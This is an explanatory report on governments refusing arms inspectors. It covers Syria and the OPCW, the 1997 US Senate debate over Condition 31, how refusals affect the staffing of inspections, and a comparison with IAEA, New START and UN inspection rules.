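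By October 2022 the team had raised 24 issues about Syria's declaration and resolved only four. The others involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. If Syria wanted to avoid questions about them, the Secretariat's refusal to travel helped it do so.

But the expert had been going to Syria for seven years and presumably knew the gaps in its declaration very well. If the Secretariat had sent the team without this person, Syria could have objected to the next expert who asked awkward questions, and other governments might have tried the same thing.

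The case also shows that a state can refuse a person in order to obstruct a mandate. Offering a substitute with the same skills can help show whether it is doing so. If the state accepts, it probably did object to the individual, but if it finds a new objection, the first was probably a pretext. The Secretariat could not offer a substitute without conceding the principle it was defending.

The expert does not seem to have been the main obstacle. After the consultations resumed, the team visited three sites, collected eight samples and interviewed three people during another round in May 2024, according to Guterres (2024), in *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*. The Secretariat still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete.

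### Delay without a refusal

Syria sometimes kept OPCW staff out by leaving visa requests unanswered rather than refusing them. Between 19 July and 10 August 2021, the OPCW asked three times for a visa for the next officer to run its command post in Damascus and received no answer. The outgoing officer left as planned on 11 August, and until 1 September only support staff from a United Nations agency remained. The same thing had happened earlier that year. The OPCW said the delays affected its planning for several other missions in Syria.

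A government that does not answer has no decision to defend. It can blame a slow ministry, and the Secretariat may not know for weeks whether the delay is obstruction or ordinary inefficiency. If a government refuses an inspector in writing, the Secretariat at least knows that it needs to send someone else.

### After the government fell

Syria's government fell in December 2024. Two months later Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, travelled to Damascus with a nine-point plan for resolving the open questions. Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) reported that he called the previous decade a deadlock. OPCW teams were visiting suspected sites by March 2025.

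In May 2026, with the new government's help, the Secretariat found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, and in August it verified their destruction. This was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. In July the OPCW also restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

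The Convention's rules on inspectors and visas were the same before and after December 2024. The OPCW gained access because the new government wanted its help in dealing with the old weapons programme. In early November 2026, a team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

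## Should a state refuse everyone of a given nationality?

Some governments have quietly refused every inspector from a particular country. The best-documented debate about this practice took place publicly in the United States Senate in April 1997, over whether to make such refusals compulsory. A proposal known as Condition 31 would have required the President to refuse all inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had violated American laws against the spread of weapons. The Senate rejected it, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the President decide about each inspector separately.

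### What the Senate voted on

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and the Senate can attach conditions. On 17 April 1997 Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, submitted a resolution with 33 conditions (Congressional Record, 1997). Helms opposed the Convention, which was due to enter into force twelve days later with or without the United States.

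Negotiators had agreed on 28 of the conditions. According to the Congressional Record, the other five, including Condition 31, needed separate votes, and senators could strike them or leave them in but could not propose milder versions.

Four of the five conditions would have kept the United States out of the Convention, at least for a time. Condition 30, for example, required China, Iran, North Korea and several other countries to join first, and the Senate struck it by 71 votes to 29. But the United States could have joined with Condition 31 in place, so a senator could support both the Convention and the ban. In the Congressional Record for 24 April, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, announced that he would vote for the Convention and singled out Condition 31 as one he particularly hoped to keep.

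The Senate struck it anyway. That evening it approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, with only the 28 agreed conditions attached, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997).

### Which countries would the ban have covered?

Condition 31 applied to countries that the Secretary of State had designated as supporters of international terrorism, and to any country that the President had determined, in the previous five years, to have violated American non-proliferation law. It did not name the countries. In 1997, those designated as supporters of terrorism were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

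At first, the ban would have affected only citizens of Cuba and Iran, which both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Only citizens of States Parties can be inspectors, and the other countries on the terrorism list (Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) had not joined. The ban would have extended to citizens of any that joined later.

China mattered more, because it has a large chemical industry and many qualified chemists. It was not on the terrorism list, but Paul Wellstone, a Democrat who opposed the ban, assumed that Condition 31 would exclude Chinese inspectors. It would do so only if the President had found China in violation of the non-proliferation laws. Condition 30 listed China among the countries with offensive chemical weapons programmes, but Condition 31 did not exclude inspectors on that basis.

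The non-proliferation test was also unclear, because a government can impose sanctions on a person or a company without accusing their country. By June 1996, the Clinton administration had imposed sanctions on Anatoly Kuntsevich, a Russian general accused of selling military chemicals to buyers in the Middle East. If that counted as a finding against Russia, the ban would have excluded every Russian inspector. But if sanctions on individuals and companies didn't count, a government could have kept its citizens eligible by leaving illegal exports to private sellers.

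The ban could also have forced the United States to break the Convention. Besides refusing these inspectors, the President would have had to keep them out of the country, even if the OPCW's Director-General complained to the Executive Council that the refusals were hampering inspections. Suppose the President found a country in violation on 1 June, and on 2 June the OPCW announced an inspection by a team that included a citizen of that country whom the United States had already accepted. Condition 31 would have forbidden the United States to admit the inspector, but the Convention would have required it to, since a state cannot change a team after notification.

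### The case for a ban

Lott said that he strongly supported Condition 31 and that "we ought to retain the right to bar those inspectors". But the Convention itself gave the United States that right, and Condition 31 would have turned it into a duty.

Its supporters probably wanted to require refusal because they did not trust the executive branch to use its right to refuse. In the same speech, Lott complained that the "arms control bureaucracy" had refused to find clear evidence when other countries broke their agreements. A president who wants better relations with China may hesitate to refuse Chinese inspectors, but can blame Congress if the law requires it.

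Even a duty to refuse inspectors might not have bound the President completely. Clinton promised to carry out the 28 approved conditions but reserved his constitutional powers, including his power to conduct diplomacy. He could have made the same reservation about this duty.

Lott did not set out the whole argument for excluding people by nationality, but it would run roughly as follows:

1. An inspector can learn things of military or commercial value at an American site.
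2. Some inspectors will pass them on to their home country's intelligence service, out of loyalty, for money or because the service has threatened their families.
3. This is more dangerous if the home government supports terrorism or helps other countries to acquire forbidden weapons.
4. American companies cannot tell which inspectors would do this, and often the American government can't either.
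5. The United States should therefore refuse all inspectors from such countries.

The fourth step is the most important, because if the government could identify the spies, it could refuse them and admit their compatriots. A company is in a particularly weak position, because it usually hears about a routine inspection only after the OPCW has notified the government, when it is too late to change the team. The government sees the list of proposed inspectors much earlier, but the list is little more than short CVs. If American intelligence finds nothing suspicious about an Iranian chemist, the chemist may be innocent, or Iran may have hidden the chemist's links to its intelligence services well.

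This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not show that nationality is a good enough guide. An intelligence service that cannot easily place its own citizens on an inspection team can recruit someone from a country that the United States trusts, so the ban might have made spying harder for Iran without preventing it.

Helms had described a more specific danger in a letter to other senators in October 1995, while arguing against the whole treaty. Kuntsevich had helped negotiate the Convention for Russia. Helms wrote that if the Russians had not caught Kuntsevich, he or his associates might have found jobs in the new treaty organisation, where they could have learned about every member's chemical programmes and received advance warning of short-notice inspections.

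Condition 31 would have done little about this. Russia was not on the terrorism list, so the ban would have covered Kuntsevich only if the President had made a finding against Russia. Besides, an official at the OPCW's headquarters could read files and warn friends without ever visiting the United States.

### The case against

The most detailed case against the ban is in a speech in the Congressional Record for 23 April. The speaker was almost certainly Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana who supported the Convention. Earlier in the speech, he quoted a letter that the Russian scientist Vil Mirzayanov had written to him, and two other senators who quoted the same letter said it was written to Lugar.

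Lugar first argued that inspectors could learn less than the ban's supporters feared. Agreements about individual sites would specify what inspectors could see, and companies could hide sensitive equipment and papers and decline to answer irrelevant questions. Both sides had also accepted another condition, on waiving the immunity of OPCW staff who leaked business secrets.

These precautions work against a spy of any nationality, including one the government has not identified, but they cannot stop an expert from noticing things.

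#### The comparison with a jury

Lugar next argued that the United States could already refuse inspectors one by one, "just as a defense attorney can peremptorily challenge a prospective juror". In an American trial, a peremptory challenge lets a lawyer reject a potential juror without giving a reason.

Jury selection is a helpful but inexact comparison. Lawyers can usually hear potential jurors answer questions before deciding whether to reject them, whereas a government may have to judge an inspector from a CV. American courts also limit the number of peremptory challenges, and since 1992 they have forbidden defence lawyers to reject jurors because of their race. The Convention has no equivalent of either rule, so a president could impose much the same ban that Lugar opposed by refusing inspectors individually.

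#### Spies from other countries

Lugar also objected that Condition 31 would not require the President to refuse known spies from countries outside the ban, or people with a record of mishandling confidential information. If the government had good evidence against a French inspector and none against a Cuban, the condition would have required it to refuse only the Cuban.

But the President could still have refused the French inspector under the Convention, since Condition 31 set only a minimum and left other refusals to the President's judgement. The ban therefore used a poor test for compulsory refusals, but it would not necessarily have let known spies in.

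Wellstone added that the United States might sometimes benefit from admitting inspectors from a rival. If Chinese inspectors saw for themselves that an American plant was not making chemical weapons, China would find it harder to dismiss the finding. A report from a British inspector might do much less to convince a Chinese official.

#### Would other countries retaliate?

Lugar's most serious warning was that a ban was "almost certain to provoke reciprocity". He expected that other countries would refuse all American inspectors in advance, and that the United States would lose one of the main benefits of joining the Convention. He wanted Americans to take the lead in finding violations abroad. In the Congressional Record for the same day, Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, warned that Americans could not become inspectors if the United States stayed out of the Convention.

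Iran, for example, could easily have retaliated by refusing every American on the OPCW's list, which would have kept American inspectors out of one of the countries the United States most wanted to examine.

However, Iran had reasons to distrust Americans and could have refused them whatever the Senate did. If the United States had requested a challenge inspection there, Americans could not have joined it anyway. The warning was more persuasive for routine inspections, and for countries such as China that might have accepted Americans if the United States had accepted their citizens.

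Lugar's speech may also have given other governments a reason to refuse Americans. He quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a member of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, who had testified that inspections would provide information to compare with what the intelligence agencies collected. A suspicious foreign official could easily have taken this to mean that American inspectors would report to those agencies, although Zumwalt did not say so and such reporting would break the OPCW's rules. Both sides in the Senate seem to have assumed that an inspector's nationality would still matter after the OPCW had hired them.

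#### The compromise that never came to a vote

Opponents of the ban had prepared a milder version. It would have required the President to tell Congress's intelligence committees the nationality of every inspector the United States approved, and any damaging information American agencies held about them. The committees could then have objected if officials were ignoring a warning.

This would have addressed the supporters' distrust of the executive branch without publicly insulting any country. Lugar said critics of the Convention would not even consider this option. He asked senators to strike Condition 31 and put better wording in the Convention's implementing bill, which he expected to reach the Senate the following month.

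### The law that Congress passed instead

Congress passed that law in October 1998. Its rule on refusing inspectors is section 6723(b)(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. In deciding whether to object to someone, the President must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person:

- has belonged to or taken part in a group that has committed, attempted or assisted terrorism;
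- has done something that would be a felony, or serious crime, under American law; or
- would pose a risk to the national security or economic well-being of the United States by taking part in an inspection.

Even if the President holds such a belief, "great weight" does not require him or her to object. The President does not need proof, either. The rule on felonies, for instance, does not require a conviction, and it appears to cover acts that were legal where the person committed them.

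The rule on national security and economic well-being is the broadest. A president might reason that China's intelligence services can put pressure on any Chinese citizen, so every Chinese inspector poses a risk. The law refers to individuals, so the President would have to decide about each inspector separately, but could reach the same conclusion every time. The economic part of the rule might also justify refusing an industrial chemist from a friendly country whose companies compete with American ones.

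No American court may review an objection, so an inspector cannot sue because the government confused them with someone else or considered only their nationality. The following invented cases show how the law differs from Condition 31.

| Proposed inspector | Under Condition 31 | Under the 1998 law |
|---|---|---|
| A Cuban paramedic with a clean record | The President must refuse | The President may accept or refuse |
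| A French munitions specialist whom American intelligence believes to be a spy | The President may refuse | The President must give the belief great weight |
| A Chinese production technologist about whom nothing damaging is known | The President must refuse if China has been found in violation | The President may accept, or may refuse after judging the person a risk |
| A Russian officer under American sanctions for selling chemicals | Unclear, because the sanctions may not count against Russia | The President must give a reasonable belief in the crime great weight |

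Congress also requires an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to accompany every OPCW team, except, since 2000, at plants that destroy chemical weapons. In 1999 Congress let the FBI recover up to $2 million over two years for this work. Unlike a ban, an escort may deter a spy who comes from a country the government trusts, although an agent without training in chemistry may not notice what the inspector has learned.

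The same law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the inspection teams. Companies presumably feared that an OPCW visit would turn into a surprise check on pollution or safety, and wanted to keep secrets from their own government as well as from foreign ones.

### How Australia accepts inspectors

Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* leaves the decision to a minister. It defines an OPCW inspector as someone the minister has declared to be one, and the definition does not mention nationality. When OPCW inspectors accompany an Australian inspector carrying out a warrant, the Act treats them as that official's assistants.

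Silence counts as acceptance under the Convention, but under Australian law the minister has to act. If the minister overlooked a name, Australia would have accepted an inspector under the treaty who was not yet an OPCW inspector under Australian law. American law avoids this problem by authorizing any "duly designated" member of an OPCW team to inspect.

### Which arguments have held up?

Opponents of Condition 31 were right that a president did not need it, since some governments have excluded whole nationalities under the ordinary right to refuse inspectors. It is not publicly known whether the United States is one of them.

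Lugar's warning about retaliation is harder to judge because the ban never took effect. The OPCW reported only two shortages of designated inspectors in its early years, so quiet refusals do not seem to have set off a serious chain of retaliation. But a government can ignore a private refusal more easily than a published American law that excludes all its citizens on the grounds that their government supports terrorism, so the ban might well have provoked a stronger reaction.

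The fear of spying is also hard to test, because the OPCW's clean early record on confidentiality may only mean that nobody noticed a leak.

Lugar's complaint that the ban was too rigid has the best support. Libya joined the Convention in 2004, and the United States took it off the terrorism list in 2006. The terrorism test in Condition 31 would have excluded a Libyan inspector in 2005 but not in 2007, even if the inspector's career, family and loyalties had stayed the same.

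## What do refusals do to the staffing of inspections?

Refusals seem to have caused the OPCW few staffing problems so far. Each refusal removes one inspector from the pool for one country, and the OPCW can usually send someone else. A refusal matters more if the inspector has a rare skill or the refusing country hosts a large share of the work. The OPCW now has about half as many inspectors as in 2002, so each refusal removes a larger share of the pool.

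### How many inspectors there are

The first 111 inspectors trained for five months at 24 places in 14 countries before the OPCW opened in 1997. A second group trained in early 1998, bringing the total to 205 by the end of that year. The total fell to 203 in 1999 and 173 in 2002. The OPCW's 2003 background paper gives the inspectors' specialities.

| Speciality | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production technologists and industrial chemists | 42 | 69 |
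| Chemical weapons munitions specialists | 29 | 50 |
| Analytical chemists | 17 | 20 |
| Chemical production logisticians | 14 | 25 |
| Paramedics and doctors | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 111 | 173 |

Most groups grew by more than half, but the OPCW gained only three analytical chemists and no medical staff.

By February 2022 the inspectorate was much smaller. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022) lists 52 people in the Inspectorate Division at grade P-3, the grade at which the OPCW advertises for inspectors, and 33 at the next grade up, P-4, who probably include most of the team leaders. The total of 85 is only an estimate of the number of inspectors, because some of these people may have had desk jobs and some staff in other divisions may have been designated as inspectors, as some were in 2003.

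These 85 people came from 33 countries. Nine were from India, seven from Zimbabwe, six from Brazil, five from the United States, three from China and one from Russia. The next table compares their regions with those of the whole professional staff, including lawyers and administrators. The 1999 shares come from the OPCW's annual report for that year. "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

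| Region | All professional staff, 1999 | All professional staff, 2022 | Inspectorate, P-3 and P-4, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Asia | 25% | 19% | 26% |
| Eastern Europe | 23% | 13% | 14% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Western Europe and others | 32% | 48% | 36% |

The inspectorate was therefore less Western than the rest of the professional staff. A government that refused every Western inspector would still have excluded more than a third of the inspectorate.

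### Hiring rules and the seven-year limit

Article VIII of the Convention requires the Director-General to put competence and integrity ahead of a wide mix of nationalities when hiring, and to keep staff to the minimum needed for the work. The OPCW therefore cannot simply employ a large reserve in case governments refuse inspectors.

The OPCW adopted its seven-year limit on service in 1999. New inspectors start on a two-year contract, with the first six months as a trial period. If 85 inspectors all stayed for seven years and left at an even rate, about 12 would leave each year. The OPCW said in its 2025 report on readiness that 11 new inspectors had completed initial training over roughly the previous year, close to that estimate.

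Turnover limits how long a refusal matters, because a refused inspector will leave within a few years anyway. But it also gives governments more chances to refuse, because every government has to decide whether to accept each replacement. If the OPCW proposes 11 new inspectors to 193 States Parties, governments have to make 2,123 decisions, although they can make most of them by not replying.

Replacing an inspector also takes time. The OPCW's job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* closed in February 2026 for a job expected to start in August, and new inspectors must then complete their training. Applicants needed at least five years' relevant experience, or more if they had no advanced degree. They also had to pass a fitness test for working in a respirator and a fully enclosed protective suit.

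### What does one refusal cost?

The OPCW does not divide its inspectors by region or type of site, so when a state refuses one, it can look for a replacement across the whole inspectorate. If it instead split 85 inspectors into five regional teams of 17, a state that refused four members of its regional team would rule out almost a quarter of the people who could visit it, compared with less than 5% under a single pool.

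The replacement still needs the right skills. A production technologist can probably take another's place at a pesticide plant, but may not be able to identify the filling of an old shell. In 2003 the OPCW said it could only partly redirect inspectors to other work when the destruction of weapons fell behind schedule. Inspectors train outside their own specialities, which helps but does not make them interchangeable.

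An inspector may also do more than one job on a team. In 2002 the OPCW employed no separate inspection assistants. Inspectors interpreted and gave medical, security and administrative support as secondary duties, unless the host provided these services. So if a state refused a chemist who also spoke Russian, the team might lose its interpreter as well.

Analytical chemists are especially important when a team plans to take samples at an industrial site. According to the job advertisement, the chemist then leads part of the team, prepares the sampling plan and reviews the results. Refusing a team leader could be even more disruptive than refusing a chemist, because the OPCW had only 33 people at the grade that probably includes most leaders.

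A government can exploit this unevenness without refusing many people. In 2002, eight refusals would have removed less than 5% of the OPCW's 173 inspectors, but they could have removed 40% of its 20 analytical chemists, or all but one of its nine paramedics and doctors.

### How refusals add up

The combined effect of refusals by different governments can depend heavily on whether they refuse the same people. The OPCW has not published the number of refusals, so the following calculation is an illustration.

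Suppose the OPCW has 100 inspectors and 20 states each refuse five of them, chosen at random and independently of the other states. Each inspector then has a 95% chance of being acceptable to any one state, and a chance of 0.95^20, or about 36%, of being acceptable to all 20. If the states all refuse the same five people instead, the other 95 inspectors remain acceptable to all 20 states.

If each of 20 states refuses one chemist at random from a group of 20, about seven chemists are likely to remain acceptable to all the states. If every state refuses the same chemist, 19 remain.

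The OPCW rarely needs an inspector who can work in every country, so the first figure is less alarming than it sounds. For a single inspection, it needs only enough people who can work in the country being inspected. In both cases, each state still accepts 95 of 100 inspectors, or 19 of 20 chemists.

The number of inspectors acceptable to every state can be a misleading measure of how many could inspect any one state. The 2022 staff list includes 85 inspectors from 33 countries. If each of those countries refused only its own citizens, as some states have done for legal reasons, no inspector could work everywhere. But India, which would refuse the most inspectors, would still accept 76.

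| Invented case | Acceptable in every country | Acceptable in each refusing country |
|---|---|---|
| 20 states each refuse 5 of 100 inspectors at random | About 36 | 95 |
| 20 states refuse the same 5 of 100 inspectors | 95 | 95 |
| 20 states each refuse 1 of 20 chemists at random | About 7 | 19 |
| 20 states refuse the same chemist | 19 | 19 |
| 33 states refuse their own citizens among 85 inspectors | 0 | 76 to 84 |

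Real refusals probably fall between the random and identical cases. Several governments may distrust the same country or the same former intelligence officer, but when a state refuses its own citizens, other states usually accept them.

Refusing everyone from one or two nationalities would also leave most inspectors available. In 2022, the United States would have excluded only four of the 85 inspectors by refusing everyone from China and Russia. China would have excluded five by refusing all Americans, Pakistan nine by refusing all Indians, and India four by refusing all Pakistanis. There is no public evidence that any of these governments did so.

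Having inspectors whom every state accepts matters more if the OPCW wants to keep a fixed team on standby for a challenge inspection anywhere in the world. Suppose it picks 15 people at random from the 100 inspectors, and the state to be inspected has refused five of them. There is about a 56% chance that the team includes at least one refused inspector. Because the OPCW knows about refusals in advance, it can solve this by keeping a few reserves with the same skills, or by choosing the team after it knows the destination.

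### When one country hosts most of the work

The effect of a refusal on staffing also depends on how much time inspectors need to spend in the country. In 1999 the OPCW's 203 inspectors worked 14,884 inspector-days, an average of 73 each. They spent about 70% of that time in the United States, mainly because the Convention required them to be present continuously while the country destroyed its chemical weapons. An inspector whom the United States refused could not do most of the OPCW's inspection work that year.

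Even so, the OPCW could probably have coped with quite a few American refusals. The remaining 30% of the work came to about 4,500 inspector-days, enough to occupy about 60 inspectors at the average rate. If the United States had refused 60 people, the OPCW could in theory have sent them elsewhere and kept everyone's workload about the same.

If the United States had refused 100 people, the other 103 would have had to do all the work there, about 101 days each, which is 38% more than the average. The 100 refused inspectors would have shared the work everywhere else, at about 45 days each. A state that hosted 1% of the work could have refused the same 100 people with little effect, because the other 103 would have needed to spend only about 150 days there in total.

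These figures are based on the assumption that any inspector could do any job. But 88% of inspection time in 1999 went to sites connected with chemical weapons, so the limit for munitions specialists might have been much lower.

American sites still took up about 45% of inspection time in 2023, according to figures in the OPCW's annual report. Now that the American stockpile is gone, the OPCW depends much less on which inspectors the United States accepts.

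### Have refusals disrupted inspections?

The public evidence suggests that refusals seldom disrupted routine inspections in the early years. The Secretariat judged in its 2003 paper that it had enough inspectors for that year's work. Its warnings to two governments were about possible problems, so it may have acted before refusals disrupted any inspection.

According to the same paper, the OPCW carried out fewer inspections than planned in its first years mainly because of uncertain plans, late declarations, delays in destroying weapons and a lack of money. The paper does not list refusals among the main reasons. Inspectors spent more time training when there were fewer inspections than usual, which suggests that the OPCW had some spare capacity.

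Later reports do not show a clear effect either. In 2023 the OPCW carried out 196 of its 200 planned industry inspections and blamed the shortfall on "operational constraints" outside its control. It did not specify the constraints, so refusals could have contributed, as could many other things. Four planned inspections of former weapons factories in Libya and Iraq also did not take place that year, which the OPCW attributed to poor security.

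In its 2025 readiness report, the OPCW said that its own seven-year limit on staff service made it harder to keep the right balance of specialities and enough experience. The report did not mention refusals, so they were probably not the Secretariat's main staffing worry.

After Syria refused one expert, the Secretariat chose not to send the team without that person, so even the long delay that followed does not seem to have come from a staff shortage.

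### Is there less slack today?

Each refusal now removes a larger share of the inspectorate, which is smaller than it was in 2002. Eight refusals would have removed less than 5% of the inspectors then, but would remove more than 9% of a pool of 85. If analytical chemists made up the same share of the inspectorate as in 2002, there would now be about ten, and refusing two would remove about a fifth of them.

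The amount of work has fallen too. Dividing the inspector-days for 2023 and 2024 by the 85 people employed in 2022 gives a rough idea of the change.

| Year | Inspector-days | Inspectors | Days per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14,884 | 203 | 73 |
| 2023 | 5,908 | About 85 | 70 |
| 2024 | 3,530 | About 85 | 42 |

By this measure, inspectors had more spare time in 2024 than in 1999. The planned increase in industry inspections would reduce that time only slightly. The OPCW's 2026–27 budget decision (2025) provides for 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, compared with 200 in 2024. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the budget, urged the Secretariat to ensure it reached 241, the usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic. Industry inspections averaged about 11 inspector-days each in 2024, so 41 more a year would add about five days of work for each of the 85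 inspectors.

The budget decision also says that States Parties expect the OPCW to have "an adequate number of inspectors" for routine work, but it does not define "adequate". The OPCW is short of cash, which probably limits inspections more than refusals do.

Shortages are more likely on non-routine missions, which accounted for 13% of inspector-days in 2023 and 23% in 2024. Some of these missions require a particular combination of skills at short notice, so even when the average workload is low, the right chemist may be ill or already travelling. According to the job advertisement, production technologists, the largest group of inspectors in 2002, take part in these missions voluntarily. The pool for a difficult mission may therefore be much smaller than the total number of inspectors.

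Syria will probably need more of this work. Inspectors have yet to visit many suspected sites, and the OPCW also has to check the destruction of newly declared weapons. AP reported that in July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council approved plans to destroy some of them, including materials for making a nerve agent, at a site north of Damascus. Syria's new government has cooperated with the OPCW, but if it or a later government refused several experienced munitions specialists, the OPCW might have trouble replacing them.

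The OPCW says that rehiring former inspectors has noticeably improved its work. In March 2025 the Director-General also gained the power to make exceptions for other posts, so that people can return for another seven years. Rehiring may reduce refusals, because governments already know these people and have often accepted them before. However, a host government may refuse an inspector who annoyed it in the past.

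### Do refusals influence who gets hired?

The OPCW has a practical reason to prefer candidates whom most governments will accept. In 1999, for example, it would have made little sense to hire a munitions specialist whom the United States was certain to refuse. But no public evidence shows that the OPCW rejects candidates for this reason.

The OPCW's published hiring rules do not mention whether governments would accept an applicant as an inspector. A panel of Secretariat staff assesses applicants and recommends candidates to the Director-General, who makes the appointment. The 2026 advertisement mentioned the fitness test and the seven-year limit, but not that a government could refuse to let an inspector work on its territory.

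The nationalities of the inspectors do not show whether refusals affect staffing. In 2021 Russians submitted 76 applications for P-3 jobs across the Secretariat, and Iranians submitted five. In February 2022 the inspectorate had one Russian and no Iranians at grades P-3 and P-4. Caution about nationalities that many governments distrust is one possible explanation, but the figures are hard to compare because the applications also covered jobs outside the inspectorate and the OPCW had hired its inspectors over several years. The OPCW also employed an Iranian at grade P-4 in the division that handles verification at headquarters.

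But member states have also pushed for a better geographical balance among the staff. They adopted a plan for this in 2023, and their 2025 budget decision urged the Director-General to keep paying attention to it. The seven-year limit regularly creates vacancies that the OPCW can use to change the mix of staff. The OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) pointed out that filling these vacancies affects the composition of the staff.

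If refusals influence hiring, they probably do so informally. A recruiter who remembers that several governments refused the last inspector from a certain country might choose someone from elsewhere next time, without recording why. Such choices would also reduce the number of refusals, so a low number would not prove that governments had no influence over who became an inspector.

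## What happened when other arms inspectors were refused?

Refusals have caused more trouble for other inspectorates than for the OPCW. Iran has repeatedly barred inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023 it removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Iraq expelled the American members of a United Nations commission in November 1997, but let them back eight days later. One important difference is that Iran had a legal right to refuse inspectors, whereas Iraq had none and faced a united Security Council.

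### The IAEA's rules

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's model for these agreements, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires it to get a state's consent for each inspector. The Director General sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state does not have to give a reason for refusing, and it can object at any time after accepting someone. In either case, the agency must propose someone else.

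This resembles the OPCW's procedure but gives the host more freedom. The Director General may designate only people the state has accepted, and silence does not count as acceptance under the model agreement. A state can also end a designation faster, because the Director General must "immediately" confirm that it has ended when the state asks, whereas an OPCW inspector stays designated for another 30 days.

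The model agreement also lacks the OPCW's rule against changing a team after notification. If the IAEA tells a state on Monday that a particular specialist will visit a fuel factory the following Monday, the state could apparently ask on Tuesday for that person's designation to end. States have less time to make such requests at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, where the IAEA may give only 24 hours' notice. The IAEA can also carry out some routine inspections with no notice.

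Under the IAEA's model agreement, if a state's "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The IAEA's early rules for inspectors had a similar arrangement. The Board can take "appropriate action", which the model agreement does not define. But if the Board finds that the IAEA can no longer verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

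States can also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA access to more places. Under the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), a state has three months to reject an inspector, which gives it more time to investigate them, but silence counts as acceptance. The state must issue a visa within a month of a request, and the visa must be valid for at least a year. The state can still have the designation withdrawn later.

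Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. Its standard safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

### Treaties with other rules

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the host to object to an inspector only on certain grounds. According to NTI's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could reject someone it had previously accepted if that person:

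- was under indictment for a crime on its territory;
- had a criminal conviction or had previously been expelled by the host; or
- had broken the rules governing inspections.

The other side then had to recall the inspector at once, even in the middle of a visit, and remove the inspector's name from its list. OPCW inspectors have more protection during a visit.

New START let the host reject any member of the inspectors' flight crew simply as "unacceptable", probably because the other side could replace a pilot more easily than a missile expert. The inspection protocol of the earlier START I treaty, also reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limited objections to inspectors in much the same way as New START did.

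The two nuclear rivals had practical reasons to give up the right to refuse each other's inspectors at will. Each side knew that the inspectors worked for the other government, and could prepare its bases accordingly. Each also wanted its own experts admitted in return. An unlimited right to refuse would have let either country remove the other's best inspectors one by one.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is closer to the chemical weapons rules. Governments receive a list of inspectors and accept them in advance. According to Proposition One's *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a government then has 48 hours to issue a visa after an inspector applies. The short deadline makes sense because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly. Canada's law on the treaty, published by Justice Canada, defines an inspector as someone the Director-General has nominated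 and Canada has accepted. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tested these rules in a real inspection.

The United Nations commissions in Iraq had the toughest rules. The Security Council imposed inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and gave Iraq no right to choose or refuse inspectors. The table compares the main systems.

| Inspectorate | Must the host have specific grounds? | Time to refuse a new inspector | Can the host remove someone after notice of a visit? | Who can respond? |
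|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | No | 30 days, and silence means acceptance | No | Executive Council |
| IAEA, standard agreement | No | 30 days, but the state must accept | Apparently yes | Board of Governors |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | No | Three months, and silence means acceptance | Apparently yes | Board of Governors |
| New START | Yes | Not compared here | Yes, on the listed grounds | The other government |
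| UN commissions in Iraq | No right to refuse | None | No | Security Council |

### Iran refuses 38 inspectors

On 22 January 2007 a senior member of Iran's parliament, Alaeddin Borujerdi, announced that Iran would not admit 38 IAEA inspectors. A committee responsible for carrying out a parliamentary law had made the decision, according to Dawn's *IAEA asks Iran to reverse decision* (2007). Two days later the IAEA wrote to Iran asking it to reconsider.

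Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in Resolution 1737. The headline of Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007) links the refusals to countries that had backed the resolution, but the article also quotes an unnamed Iranian diplomat who said Iran denied entry to inspectors who behaved unprofessionally.

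These explanations are hard to reconcile. A government would need to check each inspector's record to object to misconduct, but only their nationality to punish hostile countries. Iran could have had both motives, but it did not have to prove either. A government spokesman said that screening inspectors was "the legitimate right of all governments", according to VOA's *Iran* (2007).

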